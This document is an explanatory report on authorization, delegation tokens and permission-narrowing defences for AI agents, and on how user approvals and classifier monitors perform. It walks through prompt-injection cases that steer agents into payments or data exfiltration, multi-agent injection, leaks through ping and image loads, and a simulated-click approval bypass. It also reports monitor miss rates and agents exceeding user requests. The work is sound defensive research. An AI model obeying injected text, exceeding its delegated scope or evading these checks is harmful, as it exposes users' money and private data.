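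Companies already manage identities for programs, usually called service accounts. An agent is harder to manage because it chooses its own actions and may start other agents that exist for only a few seconds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that no existing type of credential is sufficient alone. For instance, a plain access key works for anyone who has it. A credential tied to one running program is harder to misuse if stolen, but it doesn't identify the user the program serves.

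One recommendation is to give each agent a permanent record and short-lived tokens for its work. The record would list the agent's owner, the tools it may use, and whether it may create other agents. It would also show whether the agent is registered, active, suspended or retired, and the organisation would keep it after retirement so that old log entries still made sense. Someone should also review the record when the agent's tools change, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later get a payment tool without any change to its code.

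Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, provides records of this sort for companies that manage their logins with Entra. Each agent gets an identity in the company's directory and a human sponsor responsible for it. Administrators can apply access rules to one agent or to every agent created from the same template. An agent can act for a user or under its own authority, so a company using Entra Agent ID still has to choose between the arrangements in the last two rows of the table above.

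A company directory is less helpful when Ana's agent contacts a shop that has never heard of the company. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards, addressed this problem in its October 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which recommends delegation over impersonation. The paper concludes that existing standards work reasonably well when one organisation controls both the agent and the services, but leave gaps when agents work across organisations, run for long periods without the user, or pass tasks to other agents.

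To fill those gaps, several people have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that different kinds of token have no consistent way of using the existing `act` entry. The draft would also let a token record what type of actor it names, so a shop could recognise an AI agent from any supplier without keeping its own list of agents' names.

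Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A draft is therefore a proposal that the IETF has not necessarily endorsed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and asked for comments. The centre proposed a project showing how companies could apply existing standards. The project would produce practical guidance rather than binding rules.

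### How a read-only limit gets lost

Identity becomes more complicated when agents delegate to each other. Surapani and colleagues give an example that begins with a harmless request. With Ana as the user, it goes like this:

1. Ana asks her main agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox.
2. The agent reads an email that contains a stranger's instruction to make a payment.
3. It passes the payment to a sub-agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the limit that this task is read-only.
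4. The sub-agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service confirms that the credential is genuine and sends the money.

Naming every agent in the chain would not have stopped this. Under the token exchange standard, a token can record the chain by placing one `act` entry inside another, showing that the finance agent was acting for the main agent, which was acting for Ana. But the standard requires services to base their decisions only on the token's main entries and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". The payment service would therefore consider only Ana and the finance agent, who are both allowed to make payments.

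The missing limit belongs in the token's scope. Let S₀ be the permissions Ana gave for this task, S₁ the permissions the main agent received, S₂ those it passed on, and so on. No hand-over adds authority if

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

which means that each set contains the next. In the example, S₀ permits only reading invoices, but the finance agent could also pay them, so the condition fails at the hand-over. If the finance agent had received a token limited to reading invoices, the payment service would have refused it.

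This works only if the finance agent has no other credential to fall back on. Finance agents are likely to have one, because some of their tasks involve payments. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent would then have two sources of authority. It would have to use the token for the task rather than its general credential, and the payment service would have to require such a token.

Surapani and colleagues note that a tool call may be appropriate as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth, after the work has passed through several agents. A token can also remain valid after the task is finished.

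The token exchange standard allows permissions to shrink at each hand-over but does not require it. It also has no common method for checking that the recorded chain is complete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and disclose a chain, some of which let the recipient verify it. A verified chain would help Ana find out which agent dropped the limit, but somebody still has to set the limit and enforce it.

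### A test with a completely hijacked model

*Delegation Without Trust* examines what identity and delegation can achieve if an attacker controls everything the model writes. Under its standard, a hijacked agent must not be able to exceed the authority it received, a stolen token must not work for another program, and every action must be traceable.

They first built a simple system that imitated common practice. The main agent had one broad token, which it shared with its sub-agents and tools, and the model decided which actions were acceptable. Four kinds of attack all succeeded: misusing the agent's legitimate authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent.

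The researchers then looked at four frameworks. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's written rules. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provided none of the eight protections the researchers had defined, which include permissions that shrink at each hand-over and checks made outside the model. None of these three is presented as an authorization system. MCP provided some of the protections.

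The researchers propose a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent hands a sub-task to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only that sub-task and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting the model.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The four kinds of attack | The broker blocked all four |
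| 11 attacks on the broker's own design | It resisted all 11 |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | It accepted none |
| Actions open to a hijacked sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 with a shared token; 1.5 on average with the broker |
| Time to check one tool call | About 2.6 millionths of a second |

Some of these results are less informative than they look. A random forgery will almost never pass a sound digital signature check, so the third row mainly rules out a gross programming error. The figure of 1.5 actions reflects how small the researchers made the sub-tasks. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the general pattern that a hijacked sub-agent's reach no longer grows with the size of the system.

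The speed removes one excuse for skipping the check. But the test used invented tools and resources, and the researchers have not yet connected the broker to the frameworks or to a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and have not released the broker's code. They also found that a stolen token works if the thief can pass as the agent it belongs to, so the design relies on identities that are hard to fake.

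The broker succeeds against the first kind of attack only in that it stops a hijacked agent from using authority outside its assigned task. If the task includes sending mail, the broker has no basis for blocking a message to an attacker.

### A named agent with all of Ana's permissions

Suppose every identity measure is in place when the stranger asks for the bank statement by email. The agent has a registered name, and its token is genuine, expires in a minute and names Ana as the user. The mail provider still sends the statement, because Ana and her agent are both allowed to send it.

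Let R be the actions that Ana may take at the provider, and L the actions that the provider allows her agent. The agent can then cause any action in

R ∩ L

that is, any action in both sets. If L contains everything in R, the agent has exactly Ana's authority and its separate name has removed nothing. The benefit of delegation is that L can be smaller than R.

Surapani and colleagues describe the remaining problem as one of two separate histories, a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where each piece of text came from. Tokens cover the history of authority. In the invoice example, a complete version of that history would run from Ana through her agents to the payment. The stranger wouldn't appear in it, because nobody gave the stranger any authority. Deciding whether the payment was legitimate also requires the history of the text.

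### Registration and tracking

Registering an agent takes work, so people may avoid it. Surapani and colleagues warn of "shadow agents", which employees set up with their own logins or a shared key and never report. A slow approval process makes these more likely, leaving the company with less information than before. They propose making the official route easier than the unofficial one, for example by issuing limited credentials automatically.

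Ana has no IT department, so her agent's maker or her login provider would have to register the agent for her. This is feasible, since she already approves apps with a click, but it gives the large login providers another role in deciding which software people can use.

Another objection is that agent identities make people easier to track. If agent-7 has the same name everywhere, a shop and a newspaper could compare records and discover they share a customer. A full chain of delegation also reveals which companies' agents Ana uses and perhaps who employs her.

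Services don't need all of this. Her login provider could give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, and each service could still apply rules and revoke access. Jones and colleagues advise including only the necessary data in a token, and mention that the token may represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user. Several of Prasad and colleagues' options disclose only part of the chain. The drawback is that an investigator would need the login provider's help to link attacks at different services.

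### Does Ana's permission let her agent into a shop?

A service that can recognise agents can also turn them away. Amazon has been trying to do this for more than a year, and its dispute with the AI company Perplexity has produced the first appeal ruling on whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to use a service.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, objecting to what this report calls impersonation. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

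Amazon had a strong precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit appeals court let Facebook bar a company called Power Ventures, even though users had willingly shared their logins with it. Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by continuing to access Facebook after a written demand to stop. A lower court ordered Comet's assistant off Amazon, but in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

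On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person". On their reading, the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably had not broken the hacking law. They also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals.

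The court's conclusion is debatable on the facts. According to the opinion, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon. Perplexity therefore does more than supply the software. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, still thinks the court was right, because users operate the assistant and the requests to Amazon are theirs.

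Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" from agents and are best placed to do so, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling covers only access under the hacking law and a similar California law, on the evidence in this case, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The court adds in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ana's permission may therefore protect the agent's maker from a hacking claim even if she breaks her contract with Amazon.

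Amazon has since turned to contracts. On the evening of 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

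Amazon's complaints about Muse mix security with business. The company objects that the agent does not identify itself and appears to store customers' logins. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses logins from secure storage but cannot see them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which has little to do with security.

The first objection is reasonable, because a shop that can't recognise an agent can't set stricter rules for it. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so makers have a reason to keep theirs anonymous as long as services respond by excluding agents. A delegation token offers a compromise only if services use it to limit agents rather than ban them, and no technical standard can require that.

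The court's reasoning could also count against Ana if someone else manipulates her agent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users instead of Perplexity. If a stranger's product review got Ana's agent to place an order, the order could be considered hers because the agent is treated as her tool, even though she never chose to buy anything. The judges did not decide such a case.

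## Can an agent's permissions be narrowed to the task?

Developers can narrow an agent's permissions to its task if the user's request determines which actions the task needs. This is much harder if the agent has to read other people's text to find out what to do, because an attacker may have written some of it. The strongest designs let the agent use information from such text but don't let the text determine actions or recipients, and agents built this way complete fewer tasks.

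### The intersection rule

At an online service, Ana's agent can cause any action in R ∩ L, where R is what Ana may do and L is what the service ever allows her agent to do. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege calls for a third limit, T, the actions that the present task needs. The agent's effective permission is then

R ∩ L ∩ T

so an action has to be in all three sets. Suppose Ana asks her agent to "summarise this month's invoices".

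| Action | May Ana do it? | May the agent ever do it? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this month's invoice emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the rest of her mail | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Send an email | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Pay from her bank account | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Run a shell command | Yes | No | No | Blocked |

The permission to read should also expire when the agent delivers the summary, which a short-lived token can enforce.

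An attacker can still get the agent to read an email by putting "invoice" in the subject line, and the email may steer the model. But the agent cannot send anyone a bank statement, however persuasive the email is. The worst the attacker can do is corrupt the summary, for example by adding a bill that Ana does not owe.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar scheme for companies, with a permission ceiling for each role, a classifier that recognises the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. The reasoning is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received.

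A list of permitted tools is too coarse to narrow an agent's permissions to its task. Surapani and colleagues also want limits on the arguments of each call, on how much data comes back to the model, and on what a sub-agent receives. In Ana's case, a program outside the model has to restrict the "read mail" tool to invoices from this month.

### "Pay what is due"

Ana now changes the task to "pay what is due". The agent needs permission to make payments, but the names, accounts and amounts are in emails it has not read yet. The permissions for the summary depend only on her request, whereas those for the payments also depend on her mail:

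T(summary) = f(request)

T(payments) = f(request, emails)

Anyone can send Ana an email, so anyone can try to change the second T. If someone writes to her that a supplier has moved to a new bank account, a system that works out T from her mailbox will permit a payment to that account. R and L don't prevent this, because Ana may pay anyone and her agent may make payments.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-dependent if different data would require different tool calls or a different final answer. Its example is a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, where the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the list. Even the invoice summary is data-dependent by this definition, since its wording varies. Unlike the to-do request, though, the summary needs the same permissions whatever the emails contain,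 which is the important difference for security.

A developer can reduce the dependence with an approved list like ScopeGate's, containing only suppliers Ana has paid before. The agent then can't pay a genuine bill from a plumber who came for the first time last week.

### Who writes the rules?

Before a program can enforce T, someone has to write it as rules. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a website for managing software projects). The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session.

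The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires a different policy. The developer could have the agent clear its memory and derive a new policy from the new request. This is secure, but the agent loses what it learned. If the agent keeps its memory, the new policy has to be written while the issue, which may contain an attacker's text, is still in the prompt.

Ana knows what she wants but is unlikely to write rules for every request. A developer or a company's administrator can write rules, but only before knowing the task. That leaves a model, which can turn a request into rules within seconds but may misjudge what the request covers. For instance, "comment that we're done" leaves it unclear whether the agent may also close the issue. If the model's rules are too narrow, the agent can't complete the task, and if they are too broad, an attacker can use the extra permissions.

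The rules also depend on what the model reads before writing them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts what a task needs and sets a limit on the agent's authority before the agent has seen any project files or tool output, so a stranger's README can't raise the limit. But Ana's request may contain a stranger's words if she pastes in part of a web page, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

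*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a user, administrator or developer should set the policy, and that outside content alone should never be able to expand it. It concedes that even a perfectly enforced policy may not match what the user meant.

### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model choose the permissions. They start from OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that a service already lets users grant to other programs. Their system works in four steps:

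1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform, such as searching for messages and reading them.
2. A solver finds the smallest permissions that cover the plan.
3. If Ana has not already granted them, MiniScope asks her to allow them always, once or for this session, or to refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each operation against what she granted, and only then adds her real login to the request. The agent never holds the login.

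In the second step, each scope s has a cost, which is the number of operations it permits. The solver sets x(s) to 1 for each scope it chooses and to 0 for the others, and it looks for the choice that minimises

Σ cost(s) × x(s)

while making sure that at least one chosen scope permits each planned operation. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately would not always work, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route.

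Which set of scopes is minimal depends on how the developer weights them. By default, permission to delete a calendar counts no more than permission to read one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. If two sets of scopes tie, someone has to decide which kind of access is more dangerous.

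Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They also asked several models to pick the smallest sufficient scopes for the same plans. The best commercial models of the time matched MiniScope's solver in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly granted too much access. Newer models may do better, but a developer who has a plan and a list of scopes has little reason to use a model instead of a solver for this step.

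The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading email but also requested permission to change and delete it.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The evaluation did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope guarantees that the agent can't perform an operation outside the granted scopes, but scopes can be broad. For the invoice summary, it would request read-only access to Gmail, which covers the whole mailbox. If Ana asked the agent to reply to an email, the permission to send would cover every possible recipient.

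### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Each proposed change goes to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set that the proposed policy would allow. If

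A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the change adds nothing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. Even if an attacker fools the model that writes the rules, the agent's permissions can't grow unless someone or something approves the change.

In Progent's main example, Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so Progent asks for approval to expand the policy. When the agent learns Alice's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to her. One of the recent emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. Forwarding requires permission to send email, which either is never added to the policy or triggers another request for approval.

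On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the Agent Security Bench, which has ten scenarios and more than 400 tools, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 79.4% to 76.3% when there was no attack. Under attack, it raised the share from 54.0% to 61.3%, because the undefended agent often failed to finish the user's task.

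In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. The solver's guarantee therefore gave no protection, and the low rates depended on the policy-writing model rarely proposing a dangerous rule. When they simulated careful review instead, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so a user would not have had to review changes constantly. Progent also uses a model after each tool call to check whether the rules may need to change, which adds time and expense that Shi and colleagues do not quantify.

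The instruction "Pay what is due" would still be difficult. The first policy can't name the payees, so each new payee requires expanding the policy. Progent ensures that nobody can add a payee silently, but its solver can't distinguish a plumber who is owed money from a fraudster. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

### Tracking where data came from

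Another group of designs records where each piece of data came from. The idea began in 2023, when Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and selects the actions to take, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, which developed this into a full system.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program before the agent reads anything. For Ana's payments, it might look like this:

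```
emails = search_mail("invoice", since="2026-12-01")
for e in emails:
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", e)
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software outside both models, then runs these lines. An email containing an instruction to forward a bank statement may fool the quarantined model, but none of the lines forwards anything, and neither the email nor any other untrusted text can add one that does.

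A forged invoice can still determine who gets paid, because it can supply `bill.account`. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Ana's policy could refuse any payment unless the account number came from her list of suppliers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents such checks as a complement to a sandbox, which can't distinguish one permitted email from another.

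*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's guarantee depends on correct tags. When Choi and colleagues planted false data instead of instructions, their attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode. The code had dropped the "untrusted" tag when the quarantined model extracted values from a tool's output. A stricter mode, which also tracks indirect influence, reduced the rate to zero. Choi and colleagues add that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

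FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time, but labels everything the model reads. If two pieces of data are combined, the people who may read the result are

readers(a and b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If Ana and a supplier may read an invoice, and Ana and her accountant may read a bank statement, then only Ana may read a summary of both. FIDES can therefore block the agent from sending the summary to the supplier or the accountant. It tracks trust in a similar way, so anything that depends on untrusted text becomes untrusted.

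If the planning model reads a stranger's email directly, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and can block consequential actions. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email in a variable that the planning model can pass along without reading. If the planning model needs a fact from the email, a quarantined model can return it in a restricted format, such as yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions.

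With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues also tested it with the policy checks off, and its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. FIDES did better because hiding untrusted text preserved permissions that the basic agent lost by reading it.

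### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The first agent fetched the data, which contained an injected instruction. The second put the data into a sentence and sent it to the third. Although each agent followed its own rules, the third treated the whole sentence, including the injected instruction, as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

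The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions that no tool output may influence. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

The multi-CaMeL tests used five models and an adapted version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models accounted for most of the failures without CaMeL. Claude Fable 5 failed 1.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 never did, so these attacks were too weak to show what multi-CaMeL adds to a strong model. The tests also ran without policies on data, so a forged account number in a legitimate payment would still have worked.

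Success rates fell more on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, than on AgentDojo. Using CaMeL for each agent lowered them by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered them further, by 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any of that output.

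### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A simpler rule of thumb for the agent as a whole is that it should never have all three of these abilities: accessing private data, reading text an attacker can write, and sending information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

| What the developer removes | What the agent can still do | What it can no longer do |
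|---|---|---|
| Private data | Research a topic online and send the results to someone | Use Ana's mail or files |
| Untrusted text | Send Ana's own documents to people she names | Read incoming mail or web pages |
| Outbound communication | Summarise her invoices | Reply to anyone |

A developer can apply the rule without predicting each task. But a mailbox already combines private data with text from strangers, so an agent that follows the rule can't both read Ana's email and send email for her.

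Ways of sending data are also easy to miss, like the address lookups that leaked data from browser agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that used the same route through `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code let `ping` run without approval. In another case, ChatGPT's Mac app leaked conversations by loading an invisible image whose address contained the user's data.

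Dividing the three among separate agents does not help if the agents can instruct each other, as the job applicant experiment showed. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues more generally that a review should consider what an agent could do through every other agent it can influence, because permissions that look harmless separately may be dangerous together.

The rule is only about stolen data, so an agent that follows it could still damage or delete files.

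### Agents that click on screens

All these methods work only if a program can determine what an action does. A rule can check the recipient of `send_email(to, subject, body)`. An agent that operates a screen issues commands such as `click(x, y)`, and the same click could open a menu, delete a file or approve a payment, depending on what is at that point. For this reason, Progent doesn't cover such agents.

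In a browser, a developer can write rules for what a click causes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the requests a browser sends to websites. Clicking the "Comment" button on issue 745 produces a request to add a comment to that issue, and a rule can allow only that request. The website's developer has to describe what the site's requests mean. A click in an ordinary desktop program may not produce such a request.

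*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must write a plan in advance with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A second model looks at the screen and identifies which branch applies. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

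The evaluation used 109 tasks from OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the model completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts, but a user would need some way to recognise which attempt had succeeded. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens, because it called the planning model again at every step.

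An attacker can't add an action to such a plan but can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped only some versions of this attack. A policy on clicks could not have helped, because the plan included a click.

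### Do narrow permissions make an agent useless?

The objection to all of this is that people want agents precisely because they don't have to specify everything in advance.

| Method | Attack success | Useful work | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope, ten services | Not measured | Unaffected within granted scopes, by design | 1–6% more time; confirmation for 18–60% of simulated requests |
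| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% of tasks | Approval for 6% of rule changes; extra model calls |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Untrusted text can't add actions | 84% to 77% of tasks | A second model and a special interpreter |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | None succeeded, with suitable policies | 6.3% lower with policy checks off | Someone must label the data sources |
| CaMeL in each of several agents | 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on AssetOpsBench | Documented formats for all tool output |
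| CaMeL for screens, OSWorld | Untrusted text can't add actions; false cues still work | 28% of previously solved tasks on the first attempt | 1.88 times the tokens |

For tasks that use well-defined tools, narrowing an agent's permissions mostly leaves it as useful as before. Progent lowers task completion by three percentage points and CaMeL by seven, which is no more than the difference between many models, and an undefended agent also completes fewer tasks when attacked. FIDES's results suggest that a better design can recover some of the tasks lost to strict rules. Stronger models generally lose less because they write better plans.

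But the benchmarks probably understate how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) criticises existing tests for having simple tasks, little open-ended planning and no helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that ignores every outside instruction loses nothing on such a test, although it would stop an agent from following the installation steps in a README. *AgentDyn* has 60 open-ended tasks that include helpful third-party instructions. Surapani and colleagues recommend that developers also measure how often a defence blocks legitimate actions and how much work it creates for users.

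The objection is strongest for work like "pay what is due", where a stranger's text legitimately determines the action. Even there, Ana can limit the agent's permissions by splitting the work. One agent could read the invoices and prepare a list of payments, with no access to her bank. An ordinary program could then pay the bills whose account numbers match her supplier list and whose amounts are below a limit she has set. Only the new plumber's bill would wait for her decision.

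## Can the user's approval serve as the boundary?

A user's approval can protect a few important actions if the user sees clearly what each one will do. It works badly as a check on everything an agent does, because people approve nearly every request they see, including dangerous ones.

Under this arrangement, the agent proposes an action and a person with the authority to approve it decides whether it happens. This suits the new plumber's bill, because only Ana knows whether she hired a plumber. A stranger whose email gets the agent to propose a payment gains nothing if Ana refuses it.

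Approval works as a trust boundary only if three things are true:

- Ana sees and understands what will happen.
- The approval comes from Ana, not from a program acting in her name.
- The approval covers only what she was shown.

### Do people read what they approve?

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the exceptions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it never ran anything dangerous.

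Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so Ana might read more carefully on her own laptop. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic published the study to justify showing fewer prompts. But even if Ana were three times as attentive as the average tester, she would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

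Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Users do push back on larger questions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, though presumably many of those users just want the work done differently.

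### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic responded by asking users less often. In August 2026 it made Auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's files without consulting the classifier.
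2. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the same action step by step and makes a final decision.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. A stranger's email therefore can't reach the classifier directly. But without that context, the classifier often can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel.

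The error rate of Claude Code's auto mode depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside stress test that produced the highest rate, which used deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Test | Dangerous actions the classifier missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% | Anthropic |
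| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Anthropic |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% | Machine Heart |

Many of the risky changes in the stress test never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff.

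In the study with testers, the classifier did far better than the people, who refused only six of the commands it allowed. When it missed a real action that went too far, it had usually detected the danger but counted an earlier remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic itself says Auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

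### Who made the click?

A click is evidence of a decision only if a person clicked. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, accepted simulated clicks. Manifold Security had found that another browser extension could use a simulated click to start any of nine preset tasks, including one that reads the user's Gmail. By default, the user still had to approve before the agent read anything. If the user had turned approvals off, the task ran without one.

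Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem in an earlier report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The relevant code was unchanged in eight later versions, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*.

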